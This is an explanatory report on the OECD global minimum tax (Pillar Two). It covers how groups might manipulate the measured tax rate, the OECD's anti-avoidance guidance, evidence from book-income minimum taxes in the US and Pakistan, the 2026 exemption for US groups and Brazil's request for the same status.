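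Deferred tax can also be an asset. A company that has lost money can usually deduct the loss from later profits, and it records the expected saving in its accounts as a deferred tax asset. When the company uses the asset, it pays less tax but adds the amount used to the tax expense in its accounts, so its effective rate does not fall. The model rules let groups carry forward such assets from the years before the minimum tax began.

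Some governments gave similar assets to companies that had made no losses. In agreements made after November 2021, they granted particular groups tax credits or let them write off an asset at a higher value for tax purposes. In an OECD example, a company makes a profit of 2,000 a year and has a deferred tax asset of 1,000 from such an agreement, of which it uses 100 a year. In 2026 it pays 240 in tax, or 12 percent of its profit. Adding the 100 to its tax raises the rate to 17 percent, just enough to pass that year's safe harbour test.

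Guidance from January 2025 excludes these assets, so the company's measured rate returns to 12 percent. The OECD softened the change by letting groups count up to 20 percent of the original asset in 2024 and 2025. To keep groups from using the asset faster to fill that allowance, it barred them from counting more in a year than they would have under the terms in force on 18 November 2024. The allowance does not cover deals made after that date.

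Whether a deferred tax asset counts depends on how the group got it. A credit that any company can claim by meeting conditions set in law still counts, but a credit that depends on a government's discretion does not. The OECD also excludes assets that a company created by retroactively changing an earlier tax choice, and assets that arose when a country introduced its first corporate tax and let companies start with high asset values. Of two companies with the same profit, tax payments and deferred tax assets, one could therefore meet the minimum while the other does not.

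This guidance also targets the governments that made the deals. Such a deal would normally cause a country's domestic top-up tax to lose its qualified status. The OECD made an exception on the understanding that the country would exclude the assets from its own calculation, apart from the temporary allowance. If the country doesn't exclude them, other countries can, and they can collect the difference.

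### Lowering the profit in the accounts

A group's rate also rises if its accounting profit falls and its tax stays the same. Managers can affect that profit because they have to estimate how long a machine will last and how many customers won't pay, and they can sometimes choose whether a sale happens in December or January.

A group gains fairly little by changing when it reports profit. If the group in the €100 million example moves €10 million of accounting profit into the next year without changing its tax return, its deferred tax falls by €1 million, because the country taxes profit at 10 percent. Its covered taxes are then €8 million on a profit of €90 million, and its top-up falls from €5.58 million to about €5.07 million. The next year, the profit and the deferred tax both come back and the top-up rises by about the same amount, so the group has postponed about half a million euros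 of tax by a year.

An expense raises the measured rate more if it never affects the group's tax. When a group buys a company for more than its assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill. If the purchase turns out badly, the group writes the goodwill down, which lowers its profit but often not its tax. In the €100 million example, a €40 million write-down would raise the rate to €9 million ÷ €60 million, or 15 percent, and remove the top-up. The model rules generally require groups to exclude the effects of such purchases. In December 2023 the OECD added a correction for goodwill to the transitional safe harbour, covering transactions after November 2021.

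### Combining profits within a country

When two subsidiaries in the same country trade with each other, the price usually shifts profit between them without changing the country's total. The rules therefore mostly ignore these prices, but International Tax Review notes an exception for sales at a loss. Without that exception, a subsidiary could sell a building worth €50 million to a sister company for €30 million and record a €20 million loss. The buyer would record the matching gain only if it later sold the building to an outsider.

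The model rules generally let a group average low-taxed profit with highly taxed profit in the same country, but they limit which companies can share an average. In an OECD example, a group with ten ordinary subsidiaries and two joint-venture groups in one country must do three separate tests there for the transitional safe harbour. A heavily taxed joint venture therefore cannot shelter the subsidiaries' low-taxed profit.

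### Staying below the thresholds

The €750 million revenue threshold creates a sudden jump in tax, unlike the 15 percent minimum, where the top-up grows gradually as a group's rate falls below it. A group with €40 million of patent profit taxed at 5 percent owes no top-up if its revenue stays below the threshold and about €4 million otherwise.

The rules apply only to groups that reach the revenue threshold in at least two of the previous four years. A group that normally has revenue of €740 million could therefore have one year at €900 million and stay outside the rules. If it expected another good year, it might delay some deliveries or sell a small division to stay below the threshold.

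A group could also try to change what counts as revenue. Some accounting standards let companies list unusual gains separately or set gains against losses, so two groups with the same business could have fallen on different sides of the threshold. The December 2023 guidance counts all revenue from a group's ordinary activities, wherever it appears in the income statement, plus net investment gains and one-off income. Interest that a manufacturer earns outside its ordinary business does not count. This tighter definition applies regardless of why a group presented its accounts in a particular way.

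Companies can gain less from the exclusion for small operations. A group could spread €4.5 million of untaxed profit over five countries so that each had less than €1 million. This would save it up to €675,000 a year, minus the cost of running five subsidiaries. Because the exclusion uses a three-year average, moving profit out of a single year may not be enough to qualify. The transitional safe harbour has a similar test that uses only the current year's figures.

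### Schemes built around the temporary test

The transitional safe harbour has a routine profits test as well as tests for small operations and the simplified rate. A group passes the routine profits test if its profit in a country is no larger than its carve-out there. Because the safe harbour was temporary, the OECD left several of the main rules' protections out of it, including the one on loans within a group.

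By December 2023 the OECD knew that advisers were selling multinational groups avoidance schemes that used these gaps to pass the test. Suppose a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax makes €10 million and has a carve-out of €3 million, so it would owe €1.05 million. It borrows from another group company and records €7 million of interest as an expense. The lender records the loan as an investment in shares and reports no income from it. The subsidiary's profit is now €3 million, equal to its carve-out, so it owes nothing, even though the group as a whole has earned the same amount as before.

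The OECD calls such schemes hybrid arbitrage arrangements. Its December 2023 guidance covers loans and investments like this one, as well as expenses or taxes that two companies both count. The group has to repeat the test without the expense or the tax. In the example, this raises the subsidiary's profit back to €10 million, and it fails the test.

As with the main rule on loans within a group, a tax inspector has to examine the loan itself, including the taxable income the lender could expect from it. Income does not count if the lender offsets it with old losses it had not expected to use. A loan made before the cut-off date counts as new if the parties amend it, or even if the borrower starts paying less. One type of capital that banks issue is exempt.

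The cut-off was 15 December 2022, a year before the guidance appeared. Countries whose constitutions rule out a backdated change can use 18 December 2023 instead, and RegFollower reports that Switzerland has done so.

The accounting firm PwC objected in *OECD releases further Pillar Two GloBE administrative guidance* that the new restrictions arguably went further than necessary and would probably catch common structures that nobody had considered abusive. PwC advises companies that the restrictions affect, but the complaint is plausible. If the OECD had described the schemes more narrowly, advisers could have changed a detail and sold them again.

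### What the floor has replaced

The OECD's guidance from 2023 and 2024 also includes anti-abuse measures on hybrid financing and transfers of intangible assets, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Only a few of the OECD's responses, such as the five-year limit on deferred tax and the definition of revenue, can be applied without inspecting particular arrangements. Most require somebody to find out where a tax asset came from or what effect a loan was likely to have.

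Still, these rules have to cover fewer schemes than the older ones did. Governments don't need a new rule for every new way to move profit to a haven, only for schemes that also distort the measured rate. A scheme that defeats the measure also saves less, at most 15 percent of the profit, while moving profit from a country with a 25 percent rate to one with no tax used to save 25 percent.

Countries still need their older rules. A group can still save 10 percentage points by moving profit from a 25 percent country to a 15 percent one, and groups below the revenue threshold are exempt from the floor. So far, governments have mostly added new rules to the ones they had.

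### Did American companies report less profit?

Pillar Two relies on accounting profit partly because managers want investors to see high profits. Economists have tried to test whether this deters companies from understating their profits by studying the US alternative minimum tax. From 1987 to 1989, part of that tax depended on book income, the profit in a company's published accounts.

In 1987, a company subtracted its adjusted taxable income from its book income and added half of the difference to its minimum tax base. It owed 20 percent of that base if that was more than its ordinary tax. A company with book income of $100 million, taxable income of $20 million and no adjustments had an ordinary tax of 40 percent of $20 million, or $8 million. Its minimum tax base was $20 million plus half of the $80 million difference, or $60 million, so it paid the minimum tax of $12 million. Reporting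 $10 million less in book profit would have saved it $1 million.

Five studies from the early 1990s found that affected companies lowered their reported profit once the minimum tax began. *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes* (Richmond, 2024) compares their designs. The samples were small, from 56 to 414 companies. To identify affected companies, Gramlich (1991) and Dhaliwal and Wang (1992) looked for those that had paid little tax before the reform, Manzon (1992) and Wang (1994) looked for those that mentioned the minimum tax in the notes to their accounts, and Boynton, Dobbins and Plesko (1992) used tax records. Four of the five studies also found unusually high profits in 1986, as if companies had moved income into that year to avoid the tax.

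Gramlich later helped to challenge these results. In *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management*, Choi, Gramlich and Thomas (2001) found possible biases in how the studies chose affected companies and comparison groups, scaled profits, and estimated the part of profit that managers can manipulate. They also argued that companies had less reason to lower their profits than the studies assumed. They considered the extent of the manipulation unresolved. Dhaliwal published a rebuttal the same year.

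Another problem, Richmond points out, is that a company with an unusually low tax rate one year will often have a more normal rate the next. As its rate rises, the gap between its book income and its taxable income shrinks, which looks just like an attempt to avoid the minimum tax. Richmond followed 845 companies from 1981 to 1992 and compared those that had paid less than 23 percent in 1984–86 with the rest. The gap shrank sharply in the low-tax group after 1986. But when Richmond sorted companies by their tax rates in earlier periods, before the minimum tax existed, the gap shrank by about as much.

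Without a correction for this, the estimates imply that a 10 percent tax on book income reduces that income by about a sixth. With the correction, the effect is close to zero, although the data are also consistent with a fall of around 6 percent. Companies with less reason to impress investors, such as those whose managers received little of their pay in stock options, showed signs of avoidance, but these estimates are very imprecise. The results depend heavily on the method. In a 2021 draft of the same paper, Richmond found an effect more than twice as large as the uncorrected one and concluded that companies did manage their earnings.

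A 2022 law made the United States tax book income again, through a 15 percent minimum tax on large corporations. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* found that the shares of targeted companies did worse than those of other companies around important steps in the legislation. Investors presumably did not expect the targeted companies to avoid the entire tax by changing their accounts.

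Groups under Pillar Two might manipulate their reported profits even if American companies did not. Investors mostly look at a group's consolidated profit, while the top-up depends on its profit in each country. A group can report less profit in one subsidiary and more in another without changing the total that investors see. The wish to impress investors does little to prevent this, so governments have to rely on arm's-length prices and the rules on loans.

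### A cruder base in Pakistan

Pakistan has used a much simpler minimum tax since 1991. In most of the years that *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2014) covers, a company owed 35 percent of its profit or 0.5 percent of its turnover (total sales, with no deduction for costs), whichever was more.

The two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover. Consider a company with sales of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 5 million. It should pay 1.75 million in tax. If it invents 3.57 million of costs, its reported profit falls to 1.43 million and its tax to 500,000. Inventing more costs would save it nothing, because it would then owe the turnover tax. So if companies invent costs, many should report profits of almost exactly 1.43 percent of turnover.

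In corporate tax returns for 2006 to 2010, with 23,147 yearly observations in the final sample, companies clustered at the profit margin where the two taxes were equal for them. For newer, smaller companies with a 20 percent profit tax, that margin was 2.5 percent. The main cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and moved to 2.86 percent when the turnover rate doubled in 2010.

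Companies probably did not reach these profit rates by changing how much they produced. A 0.5 percent tax barely affects what is worth producing, so they would have had to be implausibly sensitive to it. Best and colleagues checked whether companies paying the turnover tax did not bother to list all their costs. These companies left no more of the 42 cost lines on the tax return blank than others did. The researchers estimate that the turnover tax reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income, with much smaller effects for some groups of companies.

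They then worked out what a cruder base costs. In their model, a company pays

*τ* × (turnover − *μ* × reported costs)

where *τ* is the tax rate and *μ* is the share of costs that the company can deduct. A profit tax has *μ* = 1 and a turnover tax has *μ* = 0. An invented cost of 100 rupees saves the company 100 × *τμ*. The tax also discourages production by making extra output less worthwhile, and the size of this effect is

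*τ*(1 − *μ*) ÷ (1 − *τμ*)

| | Tax saved per 100 rupees of invented costs | Reduction in the return on extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax of 35% | 35 rupees | 0% |
| Turnover tax of 0.5% | 0 rupees | 0.5% |
| Tax of 0.9% with 52% of costs deductible | 0.47 rupees | 0.43% |

Best and colleagues found that the combination in the last row worked best, but a pure turnover tax did almost as well. They estimated that replacing the profit tax with a turnover tax would have raised corporate tax revenue by 74 percent without lowering companies' total after-tax profits.

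This probably understates the damage to production, which the study calculated from the model rather than measured. The calculation treats each company separately, but a turnover tax applies again each time one company sells goods to another. The tax can also wipe out the profits of companies with thin margins. If a company's profit is 0.3 percent of its sales, a 0.5 percent turnover tax is larger than its entire profit.

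That problem would be far worse at Pillar Two's 15 percent rate. A turnover tax would need a rate of 4.5 percent to collect 15 percent of the profit of a software company with a 30 percent margin. At that rate, a supermarket chain with a 2 percent margin would owe more than twice its profit. A minimum tax this high has to allow for costs, which gives companies a reason to inflate them.

Each refinement that makes the measure fairer can also give companies a new way to manipulate it. Counting deferred tax prevents a top-up on companies that merely pay later, but it also made the special deals with governments worthwhile. Simplifying the measure does not necessarily help, either. Pakistan's turnover tax was hard to evade because companies could not deduct their costs. The transitional safe harbour kept the deductions but dropped some of the checks on them, and the advisers exploited this. The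 permanent simplified test that replaces it also leaves out many of the full calculation's adjustments, so advisers will probably examine those omissions next.

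## How the United States obtained an exemption

The United States never adopted the minimum tax, but American groups still had to pay it abroad. From 2024 a US group with a Dutch holding company could owe top-up tax in the Netherlands on the holding company's low-taxed subsidiaries elsewhere. From 2025 the undertaxed profits rule exposed more of these groups' profit to top-up tax. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to exempt US groups from both charges. Low-tax countries can still collect domestic top-up taxes from these groups.

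### A threat from Washington

The Biden administration backed the minimum tax in 2021, but Congress did not pass it. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed a memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), instructing the Treasury to notify the OECD that the earlier commitments had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. This changed no tax law, but he also gave the Treasury 60 days to propose "protective measures" against countries whose taxes were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies.

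The undertaxed profits rule was an obvious target because it can let other countries tax profit that an American group makes at home. Suppose a group makes $1 billion in the United States and research credits reduce its tax there to 12 percent. Other countries could then collect up to $30 million from the group's subsidiaries, money that Congress had given up to encourage research. A temporary safe harbour protected a group's profit in its home country if the tax rate there was at least 20 percent, but it was due to expire at the end of 2025.

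On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a retaliatory tax, known as section 899. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026), it would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from any country that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American groups, or that charged them certain other taxes, such as those on digital services. The increase would have started at 5 percentage points and grown by 5 each year.

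Tax treaties typically limit the US tax on a foreign shareholder's dividends to 15 percent. Under the House version, a German shareholder would have paid $20 instead of $15 on a $100 dividend in the first year, $25 in the second and eventually $50. The Senate's milder version would have stopped at $30. The House version also covered royalties, rents, some kinds of interest and the profits of foreign businesses in the United States, and it would have taxed foreign governments on income that is now exempt.

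Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia account for about 90 percent of foreign direct investment in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service counted all of them except Canada as having at least one of the targeted taxes. Section 899 was more useful to Washington as a threat than as a source of revenue. Congress's tax estimators expected the House version to raise $116 billion over ten years, but more than 85 percent of that would have come in the first five. Towards the end of the period it would have lost money, presumably because foreigners would have invested less.

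### The agreement of June 2025

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile proposed a "side-by-side" system, in which US groups would pay American minimum taxes and other groups would pay Pillar Two. The G7 accepted the idea in late June. According to Withum's *House Bill's Proposed Section 899* (2025), Bessent asked Congress on 26 June to drop section 899, though the Congressional Research Service gives the date as 27 June. The law that Trump signed on 4 July did not contain the section.

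In a statement of 28 June, the G7 (2025) set out four principles. The new system would fully exclude US groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on both domestic and foreign profits. Governments would address any substantial risks of profit shifting or unfair competition that followed. They would simplify Pillar Two and consider treating ordinary tax credits more like refundable ones. This last proposal became the rule on qualified tax incentives.

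The Tax Foundation says that section 899 achieved one of its aims without becoming law. The timing supports this, as does the statement in which the G7 countries called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to their understanding. But the threat was probably not the only reason for the exemption. The G7 countries also mentioned the success of domestic top-up taxes, which were already collecting money from American groups in many low-taxed countries and would go on doing so.

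The seven governments could not change Pillar Two by themselves. In the statement, they promised only to discuss the principles with the other countries, so the United States gave up section 899 six months before it had a written exemption. Congress could have revived the proposal if the talks had failed. The Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) says that the G20 later made the same request, and that the January package meets both requests.

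### What the exemption covers

The exemption is a safe harbour. A group whose ultimate parent is in an approved country can choose to have its top-up tax set to zero under the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. Under the OECD package, the safe harbour covers the group's operations everywhere, including its home country, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Top-up tax for earlier years is still due. RSM, an accounting network, reported that only the United States met the criteria as of 5 January 2026.

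The Dutch holding company in the first example therefore owes nothing for 2026, but a German group with the same subsidiaries would still pay. If a US group and a German group each own half of a joint venture, the exemption covers only the US group's half.

The exemption depends on where a group's ultimate parent is based. A German group that owns an American company gets no exemption for its American profits, nor for subsidiaries it holds through the American company. Suppose the group makes $100 million in the United States, and credits cut its tax there to 12 percent. It may owe Germany up to $3 million in top-up tax, while an American competitor with the same profit and credits owes none. The new rule on qualified tax incentives should narrow this difference, since it lets the German group count some of those credits as tax.

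Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. The low-taxed country ignores any US tax on the same profit when it calculates its top-up tax, so it collects first, and an approved country must give credit for that tax. These taxes will probably make up much of what American groups owe under Pillar Two. Ireland, where many of them report large profits, expects its 15 percent rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

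Under the package, a domestic top-up tax keeps its qualified status only if it treats exempt groups like any others. A country might want to exempt American groups and charge only those that would otherwise owe the money elsewhere, but to keep that status it has to charge all large groups or none.

Governments also agreed on a smaller exemption for groups whose home country taxes domestic profit heavily enough but has no suitable tax on foreign profit. It protects only the profit a group makes in its home country, and only from the undertaxed profits rule. It replaces the temporary safe harbour that expired at the end of 2025. The home country must have had its system in force by 1 January 2026, so a government cannot introduce one now to qualify.

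### How a country qualifies

To qualify for the full exemption, a country needs suitable taxes on both the domestic and the foreign profits of its multinationals.

On the domestic side, a country's statutory tax rate must be at least 20 percent. The OECD adjusts the rate for tax breaks that apply to all income. If a country charges 20 percent but lets every company deduct a quarter of its income, its rate counts as 15 percent. The country must also have either a domestic top-up tax or an alternative minimum tax of at least 15 percent based on accounting profit. That tax must cover a substantial portion of the combined income of the large groups operating there, but it can leave out many individual groups.

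On the foreign side, the country must tax its companies on the profits of their foreign subsidiaries, whether or not the subsidiaries pay dividends. It can exempt only limited categories of income, such as oil and gas income that other countries generally tax heavily. It also needs strong rules against profit shifting, in particular rules that stop a group from using credits for high tax on business profit to cancel the tax on lightly taxed passive income, such as bond interest.

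Finally, there must be "no material risk" that the country's multinationals pay less than 15 percent on their domestic profits as a whole, or on their foreign profits as a whole.

The tests follow American law closely. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, the corporate minimum tax uses accounting profit, and the tax on foreign income excludes income from oil and gas extraction and puts passive income in a separate category. The OECD explains that a country can qualify even if it taxes certain kinds of income at slightly below 15 percent, provided that the groups earning it are likely to have plenty of other income taxed well above that rate. Since 2026, the United States has taxed some of its companies' export income at about 14 percent.

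### The American minimum taxes

The July 2025 law also changed GILTI, the minimum tax on foreign profits that Congress created in 2017, and renamed it NCTI, for "net CFC tested income" (a CFC is a controlled foreign company). EY's *Changes to GILTI, FDII and BEAT, among others* (2025) notes that the final changes to international tax were more limited than those in the Senate's June bill.

A US group can deduct 40 percent of its NCTI income and pays the ordinary 21 percent rate on the rest, which comes to 12.6 percent. It can then subtract 90 percent of the foreign tax it has paid:

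US tax = 12.6% × foreign profit − 90% × foreign tax

or zero if this comes out negative. A group that pays no foreign tax owes 12.6 percent to the United States. At a foreign rate of 5 percent, it owes another 8.1 percent, or 13.1 percent altogether. Once its average foreign rate reaches 14 percent, it owes nothing more.

The corporate minimum tax of 2022 applies to companies with an average profit of more than $1 billion a year. They must pay at least 15 percent of their adjusted worldwide accounting profit, with a credit for foreign taxes. Research and other business credits can reduce the tax, generally by up to about three-quarters.

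| | Pillar Two | NCTI | US corporate minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Groups with revenue of at least €750m | US owners of controlled foreign companies, whatever their size | Companies with profit above $1bn |
| Base | Adjusted accounting profit | Foreign subsidiaries' profit under US tax rules | Adjusted worldwide accounting profit |
| Minimum rate | 15% | 12.6% to 14%, including foreign tax | 15%, before business credits |
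| Blending | Within each country | Across all foreign countries | Across the whole world |
| Carve-out for payroll and assets | Yes | None since 2026 | None |

NCTI is stricter than Pillar Two in some cases. Under Pillar Two, the factory that made €25 million in a zero-tax country owed no top-up because its carve-out covered all its profit. An American group with no spare foreign tax to offset the charge would pay 12.6 percent on the same profit, or €3.15 million. NCTI also applies to companies that are too small to fall under Pillar Two.

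The main difference between Pillar Two and the American system is blending, or how each averages taxes across countries. Galendi Junior, in *We Are in Antarctica*, describes the American system as the milder of the two, with an effective rate of about 14 percent and worldwide averaging.

### How high-taxed profit shelters low-taxed profit

Suppose an American group makes $100 million of business profit in a haven with no corporate tax and no domestic top-up tax. It has no staff or buildings there, so a carve-out would not help it. It makes another $100 million in Germany, where it pays 30 percent tax.

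Under Pillar Two, the German tax would not affect the haven's rate, and the group would owe a top-up of $15 million. Under NCTI, the group adds the two profits together. The US tax before credits is 12.6 percent of $200 million, or $25.2 million. The credit for German tax is 90 percent of $30 million, or $27 million, so the group owes the United States nothing on either profit.

The corporate minimum tax adds nothing on the foreign profit, because 15 percent of $200 million is $30 million and the group has already paid that much to Germany. The exemption now blocks the two charges that would have collected the $15 million, so the haven profit stays untaxed.

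Under NCTI, every $100 million taxed at 30 percent can shelter about $114 million of untaxed business profit.

The exemption also changes what the haven gains from introducing a domestic top-up tax. The table gives the group's total tax on its foreign profit, including any US tax.

| The group's other foreign profit | Haven charges nothing | Haven charges a 15% top-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.6m | $15m |
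| $100m in Germany, taxed at 30% | $30m | $45m |

For a group with only haven profit, the haven's top-up mostly replaces US tax, so the haven collects $15 million while the group's bill rises by just $2.4 million. The group with German profit pays the whole $15 million as an extra cost. Before the exemption, it would have owed that amount to some other country anyway, but now it saves $15 million a year if the haven does not impose the top-up. Havens that depend on American groups with highly taxed business elsewhere have therefore lost much of their reason to join.

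Tax havens still have a reason to charge the minimum tax themselves if they host many European or Japanese groups, because those groups' home countries will collect whatever the haven does not. A haven that also hosts American groups has to weigh the revenue from taxing the European and Japanese groups against the American business it could lose, because it is not allowed to tax them differently.

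### Judging a country instead of a group

Pillar Two normally measures how much tax each multinational group pays in each country, every year. To decide on an exemption, governments instead look at a country's tax system and judge whether its multinationals as a whole are likely to pay enough. The OECD wants them to assess this "holistically, over time, and at an aggregate level".

Suppose a country has two multinationals, each with $100 million of domestic profit. One pays 8 percent in tax and the other pays 22 percent. Their combined rate is 15 percent, so the country may well pass. If it does, the first multinational owes no top-up under the two charges. It would have owed up to $7 million if governments had measured its rate separately.

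This also explains how the United States can pass the test with a tax on foreign income that starts at 12.6 percent. The test uses the average rate that American groups pay abroad, and many pay much more than 12.6 percent. Even the group with the untaxed haven profit does not pull the average below 15 percent, because its foreign rate is exactly 15 percent.

The package defines a material risk as one large and likely enough that policymakers would foreseeably consider changing the tax system because of it. This definition leaves a lot to judgment. An official could calculate the shortfall of the group paying 8 percent, but whether policymakers would act on it depends on what they think of the groups concerned and of the incentives that lowered their rates.

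Approving a tax system once is cheaper and more predictable than measuring each American group's result under the full rules, which would have required the same paperwork as before. The American government also objected to other countries taxing its groups at all. But approving a system is less reliable, because advisers can look for ways for groups to pay less within it, and no foreign government can then collect the difference.

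If an approved country materially changes its system, such as by cutting its tax rate or adding an exemption, it must report the change within three months. The other governments then "consider the best path forward", but the package sets no automatic penalty.

Governments also promised a review, or "stocktake", by 2029. They will look at how many countries have domestic top-up taxes, whether profits have moved to low-tax countries without one, and whether companies have moved their headquarters to benefit from the exemption. If they find substantial risks, they have committed to act, but they have not agreed how. They take decisions like this by consensus, so the United States could presumably block a remedy it disliked.

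The review may also lack some data. An exempt group has to give detailed results only to countries with a domestic top-up tax. It no longer has to send other governments a summary of its rates, so the review will have the least data on the havens where untaxed profit is most likely to build up. Tax authorities still exchange country-by-country reports, which show each group's profit and tax in every country, but these use cruder figures.

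### Is the exemption fair?

The main defence of the exemption is that American groups already pay a minimum tax. The G7 statement gives this as the reason for Bessent's proposal, and MSCI's *OECD Reaches Agreement On Global Minimum Tax Arrangement* (2026) reports that the US Treasury made the same point on the day of the January agreement. Groups headquartered in the United States would remain subject only to American minimum taxes.

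The argument is strongest for groups that would otherwise have to do two sets of calculations and pay about the same tax. GILTI was in force years before Pillar Two, and its successor has no carve-out. The argument is weaker for the group with profit in Germany and the haven, which falls under two American minimum taxes but owes nothing under either on its haven profit.

Supporters can also cite the OECD, which said, as MSCI reports, that the plan protects the right of all countries, particularly developing ones, to be the first to tax income generated within their borders. That right helps countries that have a domestic top-up tax. If a country does not have one, perhaps because its tax office could not manage it, American companies' profits there may now go untaxed.

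According to RegFollower, critics see the package as a favour to powerful multinationals that will cost governments billions and weaken their control over taxation. They also expect countries that want further reform to turn from the OECD to the United Nations.

European companies have a more immediate complaint, which is that they can owe more tax than American competitors on the same profit. A German group with the same $200 million of foreign profit would pay $45 million in tax, compared with $30 million for its American competitor. It could lose an acquisition to the American group because the same business is worth more after American taxes. It might also gain by merging with a US company and putting the new parent in the United States. Devereux and Vella had warned that a floor applied by one country hurts that country's own multinationals. Their argument was once about the United States,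 but it now applies to the countries that kept the stricter version.

The exemption's effect depends on how many groups have untaxed profit in places without a domestic top-up tax. As more havens introduce one, the American and German groups' tax bills become more similar. But the exemption gives some havens less reason to introduce the tax.

Some Americans would prefer to bring the two systems closer together. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) proposes strengthening the US corporate tax and coordinating it better with action by other countries.

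### Putting the exemption into law

Countries with an income inclusion or undertaxed profits rule have to write the exemption into their own law. The OECD expects countries that are late to backdate it to the start of 2026, because the exemption can only reduce the tax that groups owe. A country whose constitution forbids backdating must adopt the exemption as soon as it can.

A country that has not yet adopted the exemption cannot collect more than its normal share under the undertaxed profits rule. In the earlier example with two countries, one could collect €3.72 million of the shortfall and the other €1.86 million. If the first adopts the exemption before the second does, the second still collects only €1.86 million.

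The EU's minimum tax directive already provides for safe harbours that all member states have accepted internationally. The EU could therefore apply the exemption without amending the directive, which would have required another unanimous vote.

The OECD made the first correction in May 2026. Some companies end their financial year on a particular weekday, so it lasts 52 or 53 weeks. A 53-week year from 29 December 2025 to 3 January 2027 starts too early for the new exemption and ends too late for the temporary safe harbour. A group with such a year could have owed top-up tax on its home profit for that year. PwC's *OECD attempts to address global minimum tax compliance concerns* explains that the OECD extended the temporary safe harbour to cover these groups. The extension protects only the profit in their home country, so an American group with such a year has to wait until its next financial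 year for the full exemption.

The American rules are also still changing. Law360's *Treasury Floats Foreign Income Rules After Budget Bill* reported that in August 2026 the US Treasury proposed regulations on how companies should count their foreign affiliates' earnings after the 2025 law.

### Brazil asks for the same status

Brazil has also formally requested the exemption, its tax authority confirmed to Bloomberg Tax in April 2026 (*Brazil Seeks OECD Approval for Global Minimum Tax Exemptions*). TaxProf Blog describes the request as a test of whether Pillar Two can accommodate such exceptions. Governments had planned to assess early requests by the end of June, but they do not appear to have decided on Brazil's. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

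Brazil looks like a strong candidate for a similar exemption. Galendi Junior explains that Brazil taxes the profits of its companies' foreign subsidiaries every year at a combined rate of 34 percent, including ordinary business profit, and allows very little blending. Deemed credits lower the rate in a few sectors. Brazil also has a domestic top-up tax. Macario (2026) reports in *STF forma maioria sobre tributação de IRPJ e CSLL no exterior* that in August 2026 a majority of the country's Supreme Court backed taxing foreign subsidiaries' profits.

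Galendi Junior nevertheless thinks the exemption may harm Brazil. Brazilian companies pay far more on their foreign profits than they would under either Pillar Two or the American system. When Brazil adopted its domestic top-up tax, its Congress told the government to propose a reform of the tax on foreign profits within six months, but the government never did. It can now argue that it needs the old system to qualify for the exemption.

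Brazil has no income inclusion rule or undertaxed profits rule to exempt American groups from, so it has needed to adopt only other parts of the January package. OECD Pillars' *Brazil opens consultation on amendments to its QDMTT* describes an April consultation on the new treatment of tax incentives. Macario (2026) reports in *Receita regulamenta regra para incentivos fiscais de multinacionais* that the tax authority issued the resulting rule in September.

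Some Brazilian politicians want to abolish the domestic top-up tax. *Deputados avançam para livrar multinacionais de R$ 15 bilhões em impostos* (Lourenço, 2026) reports that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill to repeal it on 25 November 2026. The finance ministry originally expected the tax to raise about 15 billion reais in 2027 and 2028 combined. The bill's sponsors say the tax drives away investment and that repeal would help Brazil avoid American economic sanctions.

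If Brazil repealed its domestic top-up tax, most of the revenue from a German group with low-taxed profit there would move to Germany. An American group could keep the tax savings if it had enough spare foreign tax credits. Repeal could also cause Brazil's request for an exemption to fail, because a country without a domestic top-up tax needs an alternative minimum tax on accounting profit to qualify.

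## What the tax has changed since 2024

The first countries began charging the global minimum tax in 2024, but groups' first returns were not due until mid-2026, so most evidence of its effects comes from companies' published accounts and economic models. Several low-tax countries have also started to receive revenue from the tax, or at least to expect it.

### The first year in companies' accounts

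In July 2026 the OECD published its first study of how companies had responded to the tax, after years of estimates from models. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026) uses accounts and ownership records from Orbis, a global company database, to compare multinational groups with revenue just above €750 million, which fall under the tax, with groups just below, which do not. The data cover 2022 and 2023, before the tax, and one year after it began, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

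A group's tax rate can change for many reasons, such as a recession or a new tax law, so a rise among the larger groups would not by itself show that the minimum tax had an effect. The study therefore subtracts the change among the smaller groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the larger groups' average rate rose from 20 to 22 percent, while the smaller groups' rate rose from 20 to 20.3 percent. The estimated effect of the tax would be 2 − 0.3, or 1.7 percentage points. The method works if both sets of rates would have changed by the same amount without the tax, which is plausible for companies of nearly the same size.

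In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) writes that the actual estimate was also 1.7 points. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes the tax. An increase of 1.7 points would add €1.7 million to the tax bill of a group with a worldwide profit of €100 million.

Contreras and colleagues used this rise to estimate that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Thomas, reporting for Reuters. They extrapolated from the companies' tax rates rather than counting tax receipts. Those rates come from company accounts, which record the tax a company expects to owe for a year even if it pays later.

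Large multinationals pay about 44.5 percent of all corporate tax, according to Andersen's *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026). If that share holds worldwide, the minimum tax raised their total bill by 5 to 8 percent.

The comparison is most reliable for groups with revenue of around €750 million, but much larger groups earn most of the profit. These groups have more ways to hold profit in low-tax countries, so the tax might raise their rates by more than 1.7 points. But many of the largest groups are American, and the study found a smaller effect on American groups, so the revenue estimate could be too low or too high.

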